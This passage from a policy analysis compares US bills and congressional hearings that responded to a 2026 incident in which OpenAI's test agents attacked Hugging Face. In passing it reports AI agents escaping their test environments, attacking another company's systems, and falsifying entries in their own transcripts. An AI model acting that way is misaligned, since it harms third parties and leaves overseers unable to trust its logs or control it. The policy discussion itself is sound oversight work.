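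| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut down their models, and let Homeland Security order them to do so | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST write security standards for organisations that use AI agents | House sponsors announced its introduction on 3 September |
| SAFE AI Act | Require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations | Discussion draft in the House |
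| MONITOR Act | Require government approval before the release of an advanced model | Announced in the Senate by early December |
| FRONTIER Act | Set up a federal testing regime for advanced models | Revised version in the House |

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act three weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public. The bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, and the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* argues that the government has no formal way of learning when a model evades human oversight or modifies its own behaviour.

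If the Hugging Face attack had met the bill's reporting threshold, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 July, eight days earlier than under California's 15-day deadline. But the Commerce Department would set the threshold after consulting developers and other experts. If the department chose a narrow one, the federal law could miss the same incidents as California's law.

Moran also co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a Democrat. In an emergency such as a loss of control, Homeland Security could order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down a model after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a shutdown capability and up to $20 million a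 day for disobeying an order (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The state penalties are much smaller, with maximums that start at $1 million for a violation.

A shutdown power would have done little to prevent the July attack. OpenAI could already stop its tests, and did so on 19 July. It had not stopped them earlier because it did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and Homeland Security would have known even less. The power would be more useful if a company knew its model was dangerous and refused to act, or if a model was running in so many places that stopping it required careful preparation.

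The bill's less publicised provisions would help investigators more, because they would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records. If the June escapes had counted as incidents, the preservation requirement might have saved the messages that OpenAI erased when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July. CISA would decide which companies, models and events the law covered.

The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses another problem with evidence. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that NIST's standards would cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions. Such logs would be valuable because agents at OpenAI have falsified entries in their own transcripts. NIST would have a year to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to comply.

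In November, after the midterm elections, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published the broadest proposals, an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI to carry out research and development autonomously, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. These requirements would give outsiders some access before an incident, which could make investigations much quicker.

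*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR is the strictest because it would require a licence for each release. Licensing would give the regulator the kind of leverage the NRC had over Davis-Besse. But the Hugging Face attack mostly involved an unreleased model, so the regulator would also need authority over internal testing to prevent a similar attack.

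None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a considerable change from July, when the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill's critic on LessWrong pointed out that if a court struck down its federal transparency duties, the ban on state rules could survive alone, leaving companies with neither set of duties.

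### Existing law or new rules

At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December 2026, Democrats promised to investigate AI companies after their party took control of the House in January. They wanted to examine how developers protected their systems while testing models with advanced hacking abilities. Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for mandatory tests before release, reports of serious incidents to federal regulators, and access for independent evaluators.

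Some Republicans had also wanted an investigation. In September Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to open one, and sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that he called the company's conduct "reckless". Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety are Republicans.

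Republicans at the hearing argued that the government should use existing laws first. Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where those laws were inadequate before considering new ones, and mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against fraud and theft. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute suggested congressional oversight and more aggressive action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue companies for deceptive practices.

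The FTC had already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents on recent security incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This supports Chilson's point that agencies can obtain evidence without a new AI law. But the FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, which is easier to apply to a company's broken promises than to an attack on another business. It also usually keeps such investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so the public may learn little about what caused the incidents.

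Burlison's examples are weaker because the computer fraud law requires intent, as laws against fraud and theft generally do. Hawley has suggested amending the computer fraud law to make developers criminally liable for attacks by their agents, thereby acknowledging a gap in the current law.

Burlison also doubted that Congress could keep up. He asked how effective a regulation would be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology looked "entirely different" by then. The cyber reporting rule shows that this concern is realistic. It is also a problem for the Kill Switch Act, which would leave its most important definitions to the same agency.

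The objection applies mainly to detailed technical requirements. A rule that specified how to isolate a 2026 test environment might be useless by 2029. A power to demand records and question witnesses should last longer, because it does not depend on predicting how models will fail. The NTSB investigated Uber's experimental car under a law Congress passed in 1974, decades before anyone tested such a vehicle in Tempe. A short duty to report unauthorised access to other people's computers would also last longer, because it would apply regardless of the model or safety technique used.

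The White House has preferred voluntary measures. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 September leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. A new White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The task force's assessment of AI's risks and opportunities is due around the end of January.

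Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when the next one convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican support to create a permanent investigative board or pass a federal reporting law, because overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Committees need only a majority to issue subpoenas, so Congress is likely to investigate the 2026 incidents itself before it creates a specialist body.
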